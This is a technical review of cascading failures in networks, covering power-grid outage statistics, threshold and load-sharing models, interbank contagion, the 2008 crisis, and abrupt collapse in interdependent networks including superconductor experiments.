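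For this reason, the measured branching ratio depends heavily on the weather. It was 0.55 in cascades where the dispatcher's records gave weather as the cause of at least one outage, and 0.13 in the others. Dobson and colleagues warn that their method cannot show how much of the difference comes from failures spreading through the network. Sorting cascades this way also exaggerates the difference, because a cascade with many outages is more likely to include one that a dispatcher blamed on the weather. The 0.13 figure leaves out many genuine cascades that began in bad weather, and the 0.55 figure includes damage that did not spread from line to line.

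Demand on the grid also seems to matter. Between 3 and 8 pm, when demand peaks, λ was 0.36, compared with 0.25 at other times. One would expect this if heavily loaded lines have less room to take over power from other lines.

### Whether cascades gain strength

A single average for λ hides a strong pattern in these records. Dividing the number of outages in each generation by the number in the one before gives a separate λ for each step, and it rises:

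| Step | Measured λ | λ in a mixture of two fixed types |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

In 2010, Dobson and Carreras found the same pattern in ten years of utility records, where λ rose from 0.18 and levelled off at about 0.75. At that level, each outage leads to an average total of four, including itself. The increase has a large effect on long cascades. If λ had stayed at 0.28 throughout the 14-year records, generation 10 would have contained about 0.02 outages across all 6,687 cascades, instead of the 40 it did contain.

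One explanation is that each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Helbing holds that cascades in general can behave this way, becoming more likely to grow as they get larger.

But λ can appear to rise even if it never changes within any cascade. Suppose that 21% of cascades have a fixed λ of 0.55 and the rest a fixed λ of 0.13, as in the weather figures. Cascades with the lower λ soon die out, so the later generations come almost entirely from those with the higher λ. The right-hand column of the table shows the result. This selection effect reproduces most of the measured increase, though not the highest values. The records are therefore consistent with grids weakening as a cascade proceeds, but they do not establish that weakening is the main cause of the increase.

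Whatever its cause, the increase can produce a power law without a branching ratio of 1. If the chance of one more generation were the same at every step, the distribution of the number of generations would fall off exponentially. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that the distribution instead follows a power law with exponent 3.0 in the 14-year records. The fit passes a statistical test with a p-value of 0.88. During storms the exponent drops to 2.2, and the chance that a cascade reaches ten or more generations is 3.7%, compared with 0.4% without storms.

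The total number of failed lines has a heavy tail too. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fits it with an exponent of 2.56. If that fit held at every size, the average would be finite but the standard deviation would be infinite. The tail falls much more steeply than that of a branching process at its threshold (λ = 1), where the exponent is 3/2. Line outages therefore support Helbing's claim about extreme events, but not the stronger idea that power grids sit at that threshold.

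### When the damage itself raises the branching ratio

In Helbing's infection simulation, where healthy nodes earn the money for treatment, λ changes within a single run. While the money lasts, λ is at most 0.8 for a node with four neighbours. Each node has a 0.1% chance per step of becoming infected spontaneously, which starts about 2.5 new outbreaks per step. With λ = 0.8, these lead to at most 2.5/(1 − 0.8) = 12.5 infections per step, well below the roughly 31 recoveries that the income can pay for.

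Helbing also gives some nodes a one-way link to a distant node, and each link raises its source node's λ by 0.2. If the average λ reached 0.92, the same outbreaks could lead to about 31 infections a step and use up all the income. Any further increase would drain the budget. Once it is empty, recoveries almost stop, and a node can stay infected until it has infected all its healthy neighbours. On the grid, its λ can then be as high as 3, since one of its four neighbours usually infected it. Infected nodes also earn nothing, so income falls as more of it is needed for recoveries.

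Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues (2015), in *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics*, a paper that Helbing co-wrote, worked out the mathematics for a simpler case in which contacts are random. Let i be the infected share of the population, k the number of contacts per person, p the rate of infection per contact and q the rate of recovery. Each healthy person earns one unit per unit of time, and each recovery costs c. While there is money in the budget b,

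di/dt = kp·i(1 − i) − q·i

db/dt = (1 − i) − cq·i

Here λ is kp/q. If it is above 1, the infection settles at a steady level as long as the money lasts. At that level, income exactly covers treatment when the cost of each recovery, c, is 1/(kp − q). If kp = 0.5 and q = 0.4, then λ = 1.25, the infected share settles at 20%, and the critical cost is 10. If each recovery costs 9.9, a fifth of the population stays infected. If it costs 10.1, about 2% more, the budget eventually runs out and everyone becomes infected, five times as many people.

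The infection can also take over when λ is below 1, even though it would die out with unlimited treatment. Suppose the budget starts empty. The population can then afford (1 − i)/c recoveries per unit of time, while new infections occur at a rate of kp·i(1 − i). Infections outpace recoveries if i exceeds 1/(kpc). With the values from Helbing's grid, where kp is 0.32 and c is 80, this limit is 3.9%. An outbreak that starts with 3% of the population infected dies out, and one that starts with 5% infects everyone, although λ would be 0.8 in both cases with enough money.

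This is a reason to stop some cascades early, because treatment that would have ended a small outbreak cannot end a large one. Böttcher and colleagues found the same kind of sudden jump when they simulated the infection on a square grid and on a real friendship network of 2,539 US school students, so it does not depend on random contacts. Their model assumes that no help comes from outside, which they consider realistic only when a disease has spread everywhere or when logistical or political obstacles block help.

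## Overload, thresholds and whether more links protect

A branching process takes the branching ratio as given, but in a network the ratio depends on how many neighbours each component has and what makes a component fail. Many models of cascades use one of two failure rules. Under a threshold rule, a component fails once a large enough share of its neighbours has failed. Under a load-sharing rule, a failed component's load moves to those still working, as with the two power lines that fed a town. Helbing lists denser networks among the common drivers of instability, but under both rules extra links can also stop a cascade.

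### When one neighbour is enough

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models people who choose between two options, such as whether to adopt a new technology, by looking at what others have chosen. Each person has a threshold φ and switches permanently once at least a share φ of their neighbours has switched, a rule that applies equally well to failures.

With φ = 0.18, a node with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but a node with six does not, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can make it switch, which requires φ ≤ 1/k, where k is the node's number of neighbours, and stable otherwise. Each additional link makes any one neighbour matter less. In most models of infection, by contrast, each contact adds an independent risk, so more contacts always increase the risk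 of infection.

A single switched node can start a large cascade only if enough vulnerable nodes are linked to one another. The branching ratio measures this. Suppose that a node has switched, and follow one of its links. Nodes with many neighbours sit at the end of more links, so the link leads to a node with k neighbours with probability kp(k)/z, where p(k) is the share of nodes with k neighbours and z is the average degree. If that node is vulnerable, it switches and can affect its k − 1 other neighbours. The branching ratio is therefore

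λ = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1)p(k)

where the sum covers only those k at which a node is vulnerable. Watts shows that a cascade from one node can reach a substantial share of a very large network only if this value is above 1. For φ = 0.18 and links placed at random, the formula gives:

| Average degree z | Nodes that one neighbour can tip | Branching ratio λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.98 |
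| 2 | 85% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 77% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 44% | 0.91 |

Large cascades are possible only when the average degree is within a certain range, here about 1.02 to 5.76. Below this range, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, many nodes are still vulnerable because they have few neighbours, but this also limits how many nodes they can pass the change to.

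Cascades behave very differently at the two edges. Near the lower edge, most connected nodes are vulnerable, and a cascade stops when there are no more links to spread along. Cascade sizes there follow a power law with exponent 3/2, as in a branching process at λ = 1. At z = 1.05, the largest connected group contains only about 9% of all nodes, which limits the damage.

Near the upper edge, almost all nodes are connected. Most shocks soon reach stable nodes and die out. But if a shock sets off the main group of vulnerable nodes, many stable nodes then have several neighbours that have switched. They switch too, and the cascade spreads to nearly the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 6.14, where large cascades were just about to disappear. (The edge is slightly higher here than in the table because the formula assumes an infinite network.)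 One trial produced a cascade across almost the entire network. The other 999 produced only small ones, so someone who had seen only those would have judged the networks very stable.

With slightly more links, even the rare large cascade disappears, so the size of large cascades drops from nearly the whole network to zero. This is an abrupt transition, a jump in the state of a system after a very small change in conditions.

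Large cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when nodes' thresholds vary, because some nodes with low thresholds also have many neighbours. More variation in the number of neighbours usually makes the network more resistant to random shocks, but a shock to its best-connected node is much more likely to start a large cascade than a shock to an average node. Watts had no data on cascade sizes to determine which real systems are near which edge of the range where large cascades occur.

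### When survivors take over the load

The fibre bundle is the standard model of load sharing. A weight hangs from many parallel fibres, and when one breaks, the others take over its load in equal shares. Suppose the fibres' strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let F be the load on each fibre while all are intact. Once only a share U survives, each survivor carries F/U. All fibres weaker than F/U have broken, and with evenly spread strengths they make up a share F/U of the bundle. So

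U = 1 − F/U, which gives U = ½ + √(¼ − F)

At F = 0.24, the weakest 24% of fibres break at once. The remaining 76% carry 0.24/0.76 = 0.316 each, which breaks the fibres with strengths between 0.24 and 0.316, and so on. The process stops when 60% of the fibres are left, each carrying 0.4.

| Load F | Too weak for the initial load | Broken in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 28% |
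| 0.24 | 24% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 26% | 100% |

Above F = 0.25 the equation has no solution, and every fibre breaks. If the strongest fraction U of the fibres survives, the weakest survivor has strength 1 − U, so the bundle can hold at most U(1 − U), which is never more than 0.25. The strength of the survivors makes up for their smaller number only until half the fibres have broken.

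Just above the limit, the collapse takes many rounds, 14 at F = 0.26 and 48 at F = 0.251. In most of these rounds the bundle is close to half intact and loses few fibres, so an observer could mistake the slow collapse for recovery.

In a bundle, every surviving fibre helps carry the load of every broken one. *How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012) studied networks in which a failed component passes its load only to its K neighbours. Suppose each component can carry 100 and normally carries 80, and one fails under a load of 100. If it has four neighbours, each one's load rises to 105 and they fail too. With six, each one's load rises to about 97 and they survive, so two more links per component prevent the cascade here. Tessone and colleagues found that making the initial shock 10% to 50% larger or smaller changed the final damage only slightly. The safety margin, the layout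 of the network and the spread of capacities mattered much more.

### Networks with a few heavily loaded nodes

Equal sharing leaves out the routes along which goods or data travel. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, its traffic moves to other routes and may overload distant nodes.

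Motter and Lai removed one node at a time from networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had very many links. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes cut off more than 60% of the network when every node had 20% spare capacity. Even with 100% spare capacity, it cut off more than 20%. In a network where every node had three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

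In a test on a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even with 100% spare capacity. Electricity does not follow shortest paths, however, so the result shows how much the grid's layout depends on a few nodes but does not predict the size of a blackout.

More links per node reduced the damage in Motter and Lai's simulations, but they note that cost limits how many links a real network can have. Cost also limits spare capacity, so they set that capacity in proportion to the normal load.

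### What a failed component passes on

Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks*, put these models into one scheme. Each component has a fragility, which rises as others fail, and a threshold. It fails when its fragility reaches the threshold. The models differ in how much a failure adds to the fragility of others:

| What a failure passes on | Example | Sudden jump to widespread failure? |
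|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of damage | Watts's threshold rule | Yes, unless thresholds vary widely |
| The component's whole load | Fibre bundle | Yes |
| Only the load above its capacity | A bankrupt firm that repays part of its debts | No |

The last column holds for networks in which every component is linked to every other and thresholds follow a normal distribution. A firm that owes 100 and can still pay 90 passes on a loss of 10, whereas a broken fibre passes on its entire load. Cascades are therefore usually smaller when failed components keep doing part of their job, but none of the three kinds is the safest under all conditions.

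Differences in components' failure thresholds can make a cascade larger or smaller. In one of Lorenz and colleagues' examples of load sharing, components have an average safety margin of 0.2. If their thresholds are nearly equal, most survive. If the thresholds vary moderately, all fail, because the weakest components start a cascade that the others are not strong enough to stop. If the thresholds vary greatly, about half survive, because some components are strong enough to withstand the load.

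How dangerous a hub is also depends on how damage spreads, so a map of the links alone is not enough to identify the dangerous components. If the damage to a component depends on the share of its neighbours that have failed, a hub is hard to bring down, but its failure can damage many components that have few other neighbours. If a failed component instead divides a fixed amount of damage among its neighbours, a hub's failure does little to each of them. Lorenz and colleagues ran both versions on the same nine-node network and made the best-connected node fail. In the first version all nine nodes failed, and in the second only that node did.

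### Suppliers that can replace each other

The ability to switch to another supplier can also be a form of spare capacity. In simulations published in July 2026, Fialkowski and colleagues examined what happens to Ecuador's economy when that ability runs out. Their network contains 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. When a firm stops production, its customers lose inputs and its suppliers lose orders, so both may have to cut production.

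How badly a supplier's failure hurts its customers depends on whether the input is essential and whether they can replace the supplier. The model measures how hard a supplier is to replace by dividing its normal sales by its industry's remaining output, up to a maximum of 1. If a firm with 5% of an industry's sales fails alone, this value is about 0.05, and its customers receive only about a twentieth of the shock. If the rest of the industry has already lost 90% of its production, the value is 0.53, and customers receive ten times as much of the shock from the same failure.

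In the most extreme pair, the failure of both firms together would cut national output by 94%, about 257 times the 0.36% total if each failed separately. One is a small supplier of an essential input to a firm on which much of the economy depends, and the other is a large firm in the small supplier's industry. If the small supplier fails while the large firm is still working, the customer can turn to other suppliers. In other pairs, the two firms belong to different industries, but the damage from one failure spreads into an industry that the other also affects.

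Such pairs are so rare that none of the two million drawn at random was both strongly amplified and a serious threat to the whole economy. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore ran 200,000 simulations in which 100 or 500 random firms failed at once. When the damage was at least three times the sum of the damage from each firm failing alone, they looked for the few firms responsible. They found 28 pairs that could each cut national output by more than 90%. Amplification raises the average damage from a pair of failures by only 0.71%, so anyone who looked only at averages would miss it.

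The model leaves out prices, stocks of goods, foreign trade and the forming of links with new suppliers. All of these could soften a real shock, so Fialkowski and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound if the cascade takes months. Even so, an alternative supplier protects a firm only if the two suppliers do not fail together.

### Banks that share losses

Economists have debated the value of links most thoroughly for banks. Each loan between banks is a link through which a default can spread, but a bank that divides its lending among many others loses less when one of them fails.

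Suppose a bank has lent 20 to other banks and has capital of 4, the amount it can lose before it becomes insolvent. If it has lent 5 to each of four banks and one defaults without repaying anything, the lender fails. If it has lent 2 to each of ten, it survives one such default, but two would use up its capital. This is Watts's rule with a threshold of 20%.

In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) built a model of this kind and found that contagion may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it occurs. They therefore argue that the banking system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its stability. As in Watts's model, contagion happens only within a window of connectivity. In *Liaisons dangereuses*, Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues (2012) note that the frequency and extent of contagion in Gai and Kapadia's model fall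 to zero if banks diversify enough.

Gai and Kapadia assumed that banks are of equal size and linked at random, but real banks differ greatly in size and number of links. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) extends the model to such networks. If some banks have many more links than others, the system withstands the failure of a random bank better but is more fragile if one of the most connected banks fails. Differences in size make contagion more likely even after a random failure. In highly connected networks, extra capital for a few big banks greatly reduces the risk of contagion. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) likewise finds that two networks with the same average number of links can amplify a shock very differently.

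### Small and large losses

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that whether more links protect banks can depend on the size of the loss. In their model, each bank must pay depositors and other senior creditors before it repays other banks. A bank's cushion is what it has left after paying those senior creditors in a normal year, leaving aside its dealings with other banks. They compare a ring, where each bank has borrowed from only one other, with a complete network, where each has borrowed equally from all the others.

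Take ten banks, each with a cushion of 1 and debts to other banks of 10, and suppose that one bank suffers a loss. The model gives these numbers of defaults:

| Network | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, complete within each group | 5 | 5 |

When the loss is 7.5, the bank that is hit absorbs 1 with its cushion and passes on 6.5. In the complete network, each of the other nine banks loses 0.72, which its cushion can absorb. In the ring, the next bank takes the full 6.5 and passes on 5.5, and the losses continue around the ring until seven banks in all have defaulted. A loss of 12 is more than the ten cushions together can absorb. In the complete network, each of the other nine banks then loses more than 1, and all ten default.

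Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of banks, provided the debts between them are large enough. If the loss is smaller than the combined cushions, the complete network is the safest and the ring the most fragile. If the loss is larger, both are the most fragile, and a network of weakly linked groups is less fragile.

Separating the banks into two groups shifts more of the loss to the stricken bank's senior creditors. In the example with a loss of 12, they lose 2 in the complete network and 7 with two groups. The separation also saves five banks from default. Acemoglu and colleagues count the result as an improvement because each default forces a bank to abandon a project that would have paid off later.

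The size of the debts has a simpler effect than the number of links. If all debts between banks grow in the same proportion, the system becomes more fragile whatever its layout. The claim that "more connected" banks are more dangerous is therefore ambiguous, because "more connected" can mean either more lending or the same lending spread over more partners.

### Creditors who react to bad news

Battiston and colleagues give a different reason why diversification can go too far. In their model, creditors watch a bank's financial strength from quarter to quarter. If it falls by more than normal, they react, for instance by charging more interest. This weakens the bank further and may cause another abnormal fall and another reaction.

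Sharing risks with k partners reduces a bank's typical fluctuation, in proportion to 1/√k if the shocks are independent. Creditors then come to see smaller falls as abnormal and react to them, but each reaction does as much harm as before. With many partners, the bank's fluctuations are too small to offset that harm, so one bad quarter tends to lead to another.

In an illustrative calculation by Battiston and colleagues, a bank with one partner has a 6.9% chance of defaulting each quarter. The chance falls to a minimum of about 1.5% with 15 partners, then rises to 3.2% with 100. Without the creditors' reactions, it would be 0.06% with 100 partners. Large cascades are also least likely when banks have an intermediate number of partners, partly because banks with many partners gain and lose strength together, so several are weak at the same time.

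The result depends on the assumption that the reactions have a constant effect even as diversification shrinks the fluctuations. If the effect shrank as fast as the fluctuations, more diversification would always help. Battiston and colleagues defend this assumption with examples such as a fixed rise in interest rates. It is plausible for some contracts, but the model does not establish the safest number of partners for real banks.

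### How far defaults spread through loans

All these models show that contagion is possible. Glasserman and Young found in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* that links between banks add little to expected losses unless certain conditions hold, including large differences in bank size. An earlier version of the paper calls contagion "weak" if it is no more likely to bring down a group of banks than independent shocks that hit each of them directly.

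The direct losses from a bank's failure are limited to what it owes. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and owes a fifth of its debts to other banks. If its assets become worthless, its creditors lose 95, of which other banks lose 19. That is enough to bring down three banks with capital of 5 each. The danger is greater if the first bank is much larger than its creditors, has little capital for its size or owes more of its debt to other banks. Young and Glasserman identify the same conditions and illustrate their results with data on European banks.

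Acemoglu and colleagues object that leaving senior creditors out of Glasserman and Young's model in effect limits the size of the shocks and so the extent of contagion. In the example, if all creditors rank equally, other banks lose the full 19 they are owed only when the assets become worthless. If depositors are paid first, a fall of 24 in the assets' value wipes out the bank's capital and the full 19. The disagreement is partly about which creditors take the first losses, which varies between contracts and countries.

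Young and Glasserman point to other ways in which shocks grow, and do not conclude that financial crises stay small. Bankruptcy itself has costs, and the market value of a bank's debt falls when people lose confidence in the bank. This fall in value can harm creditors before anyone has defaulted.

### The crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis fits this wider view of contagion. Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that investors treated as almost as safe as cash, had just over 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt and wrote that debt down to zero the next day. Investors then withdrew money from it and from other money-market funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. The direct loss was small compared with the effect of the withdrawals.

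Battiston and colleagues cite strong evidence that contagion played a large part in the crisis, mainly through liquidity and risk premiums. Institutions struggled to borrow or sell assets for cash, and investors demanded more compensation for risk. Many institutions also held similar assets, so a fall in prices hurt them together even if they had never lent to one another.

In March 2009 Charles Plosser, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said that firms "too interconnected to fail" posed serious problems for regulators, in a passage quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues. Governments rescued several such firms during the 2008 crisis, so the crisis does not show how far defaults would otherwise have spread through their debts. The Federal Reserve lent to the insurer AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, which protected the banks that had claims on AIG. The small number of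 defaults caused by direct exposures in 2008 is therefore weak evidence that such exposures are harmless.

The 2025 review *Understanding Financial Contagion* examines whether networks of loans between banks matter as much as researchers first thought, and how these networks interact with losses from shared investments. A bank that has lost money on its investments has less capital left to absorb a default, so links that were harmless before a crisis may become dangerous during one.

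### Links and cooperation

Helbing's evidence that links can be harmful includes his prisoner's dilemma simulation, in which cooperation rises and then falls as he adds links. This pattern arises because links change whom people meet and imitate, not because of overload or debt.

Suppose two cooperators earn 6 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If everyone meets everyone and half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3.5 per meeting on average and defectors earn 4.5. Defectors average 1 more than cooperators no matter how many people cooperate, so people who imitate success will stop cooperating.

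In a sparse network, cooperators can form clusters. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 × 6 = 24. A defector at the edge of the cluster, with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, earns 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. People who can compare these payoffs will copy the cooperator. A few extra links can help cooperation spread to new places, but many extra links expose each cluster to defectors on all sides.

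The simulation is a good counterexample to the idea that more links always help. But it is a small model, and Helbing chose its payoffs and imitation rules, so the density at which cooperation starts to fall is not a threshold for real societies. People can also use links to identify cheaters and avoid or punish them, which changes the payoffs.

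## Networks that depend on each other and collapse abruptly

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. Helbing calls the risk in such combinations hyper-risk. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues introduced the standard model of this risk in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2010). In this model, losses pass back and forth between two networks and can destroy both, even if each could have survived the same initial damage alone. In *Multilayer network science*, Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) describe the study of such networks as a major turning point for their field.

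### How damage passes back and forth

The model has two kinds of link. Connectivity links join nodes within a network and carry electricity or data. Dependency links pair each node in network A with one node in network B, and each partner needs the other. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
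2. The losses break A into pieces. The largest piece keeps working, and the nodes in all the smaller pieces fail.
3. The partners of those nodes fail in B. Because B has different connections, their loss cuts off other nodes there.
4. The partners of these nodes fail in A, which may break A up further.

The process stops when the remaining nodes form a single cluster in both networks, called the mutually connected core, or when no core is left.

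Six pairs of nodes are enough to illustrate this. Suppose A connects its nodes in the chain 1–2–3–4–5–6, and B connects their partners in the order 1–4–2–5–3–6. If node 5 fails, node 6 loses its only connection in A and fails too. Node 3 is then isolated in B and fails, which isolates node 4 in A. When node 4 fails, nodes 1 and 2 lose their remaining connections in B and also fail. One failure destroys the whole system, whereas A on its own would have kept four of its six nodes.

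### Why a small core cannot survive

For large random networks, two short equations give the outcome. Let a be the average degree, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failures, and P the share of all nodes in the final working cluster. In a random network, a node has no link to that cluster with probability e^(−aP). A node in a single network belongs to the cluster if it survived the initial failures and has at least one link to the cluster:

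P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

In the coupled pair, it needs such a link in both networks:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, 1 − e^(−aP) is close to aP. For a single network, the right-hand side is then about paP, so even a tiny cluster can sustain itself as long as pa is above 1. As more nodes fail, the cluster shrinks gradually and reaches zero at p = 1/a. For the coupled pair, the right-hand side is about pa²P², which is less than P whenever P is small enough, so a very small core cannot sustain itself. The core shrinks to a minimum size and then disappears. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that this happens at p = 2.4554/a, when the core still contains a fraction 1.2564/a of all nodes.

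With an average degree of 4, the equations give these results:

| Nodes lost at the start | Working share, single network | Working share, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network keeps a large cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. The coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%, when its core drops from 31% to zero. *Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions*, a review, reports that the core also vanishes in a jump on various other network structures.

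The jump happens at an exact threshold only in infinitely large networks. In finite networks, the outcome near the threshold depends on chance. If each network has 10,000 nodes and nodes fail independently, this uncertain zone extends about half a percentage point on either side of the threshold.

A collapse can take many rounds. Suppose 40% of the nodes fail, slightly more than the pair can withstand. The share of nodes still working falls to 53% after the first round of disconnections, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. From the sixth round to the eleventh, fewer than 2% of the nodes fail per round, much like the slow stage in an overloaded fibre bundle. The share then falls from 25% to 22%, 18%, 11% and zero.

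Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which usually help a network withstand random failures, lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other. A hub may depend on a node that has few links and is easily cut off, and when that node fails, the hub fails too. For the same average number of links per node, the pair is therefore more vulnerable when the links are spread less evenly.

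### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Many real components can work without a partner in another network, for example because they have their own power supply. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) allows for this by making only a share of the nodes dependent. In its simplest case, two random networks, A and B, have the same average degree, and every node in B depends on A. If more than about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B, the collapse is abrupt. Below that share, it is gradual, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks.

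When the average degree is 4 and exactly the critical share of nodes is dependent, B shrinks to nothing once the initial failure has removed 54% of A's nodes, while about a fifth of A still works. If both networks have an average degree of 1.5 or less, they collapse gradually rather than abruptly, whatever share of nodes is dependent.

The critical share is not a universal constant. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, studied pairs in which the same share q of nodes is dependent in each network and both networks suffer the initial failures. For random networks with average degree k, they found a critical share of

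q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

which is 38% for a degree of 2, 50% for a degree of 4 and 64% for a degree of 10. Extra links within each network therefore allow more dependence between them before the collapse becomes abrupt.

Their calculation also explains where the threshold comes from. Let x be the share of a network's nodes left after the initial failures and the failures of partners, and let g(x) be the share of those that belong to the largest cluster. A node is left if it survived the initial failures and either depends on nobody or has a partner that survived and belongs to its own network's largest cluster. This gives

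x = p(1 − q) + p²q·g(x)

If x falls slightly, the next round reduces it by p²q·g′(x) times as much, where g′(x) is the slope of g. This factor acts as a branching ratio for whole rounds of the cascade, and the system collapses abruptly when the factor reaches 1. In a random network with an average degree of 4, the slope is never more than 8. If few enough nodes are dependent, the factor stays below 1 until the cluster has shrunk to nothing.

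A square lattice, in which each node links only to its four nearest neighbours, behaves differently. Near the point where a lattice falls apart, its largest cluster shrinks so steeply that the slope becomes infinite. The factor then reaches 1 for any share of dependent nodes above zero, so even weak dependence makes the collapse abrupt. A single lattice falls apart after losing 41% of its nodes, but two fully dependent lattices collapse when each has lost 17%.

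Bashan and colleagues conclude that real infrastructure is highly vulnerable, because power grids and communication networks also have mostly short links. But they paired the dependent nodes at random across the whole lattice. This implies that a control computer is as likely to depend on a distant power station as on a nearby one, which is unlikely for most equipment.

### Dependence over short and long distances

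Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated a single lattice in which each node depends on another node no more than r steps away (*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*).

| Range of dependence r | How the lattice collapses |
|---|---|
| Below 8 | Gradually, as holes grow in many places |
| 8 or more, but much less than the lattice's width | Abruptly, as one hole opens and spreads |
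| As wide as the lattice | Abruptly, through failures scattered across it |

The lattice collapses from the fewest initial failures when r is about 8, a fairly short range but not the shortest. At longer ranges, damage has to thin out a larger area before a hole can open and spread, which takes more initial failures.

At a range of 50, the cascade begins slowly. Each of the first 15 or so steps removes between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the nodes, mostly around one weak spot. A hole then opens there and grows until it covers the whole lattice. The edge of the hole moves faster when the range is longer.

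These simulations also show that a branching ratio below 1 does not rule out collapse. When dependence spans the whole lattice, the average ratio during the slow stage is about 1 at the threshold, as expected. But the lattice also collapses when the range of dependence is limited, even though the ratio stays well below 1. The early failures would die out on their own, but they concentrate enough damage in one place to start a hole.

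### Tests in superconductors

For more than a decade, researchers had no physical system in which to test the theory. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) built one from two thin grids of indium oxide, separated by a film of aluminium oxide that conducts heat but not electricity. Below about 3 kelvin (−270 °C), this indium oxide becomes a superconductor, which carries current without resistance and therefore without heating up. The material is disordered, so different segments of a grid lose superconductivity at different temperatures.

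Current needs an unbroken path of superconducting segments, which corresponds to connectivity in the model. The two grids depend on each other through heat. A segment that stops superconducting warms the segment opposite it in the other grid, which may then stop superconducting too. Current in that grid takes other routes and overloads more segments, and their heat passes back to the first grid.

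Bonamassa and colleagues slowly warmed and cooled the grids while measuring their resistance. When they tested each grid separately, its resistance rose gradually with temperature and followed the same path back on cooling. When they sent similar currents of at least about 15 microamperes through both grids at once, the two resistances jumped together at one temperature on warming and dropped together at a lower temperature on cooling. The separate tests served as a control, showing that the material and the current were not enough to produce the jump without coupling.

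The measurements give only the total resistance of each grid, so they do not show which segment affected which. The detailed picture of hot spots passing between the grids comes from a computer simulation, which also reproduced the measured jumps. *Physical Realizations of Interdependent Networks* (Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes a similar system of two magnetic networks, which researchers have studied only in theory.

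In December 2025, a further experiment showed that an abrupt jump does not require a second network. In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) passed a larger current through a single grid, whose segments then heated one another, and its resistance also jumped. The components must therefore interact in two ways, here through current and heat, but both interactions can occur within one network.

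Sallem and colleagues tested the role of heat by changing the base under the grid. At these temperatures, silicon conducts heat about 50,000 times better than glass, so a grid on glass keeps more of its heat. At 100 microamperes, the grid on glass changed abruptly while the one on silicon changed gradually. At 170 microamperes, both changed abruptly. This is strong evidence that heat causes the abrupt change, and the group's simulations showed the same pattern.

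Near the threshold, resistance in these systems can stay almost constant for tens or hundreds of seconds before the collapse, so even an abrupt transition may take minutes.

These experiments did not vary the range of dependence step by step. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) notes that theory and experiment on superconductors had covered only two extremes, single networks and coupling of unlimited range. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, October 2026) filled this gap with simulations, which showed the same three kinds of transition that Xue and colleagues found. The transition is gradual at short range, happens through a spreading region at intermediate range, and happens across the whole system at long range.

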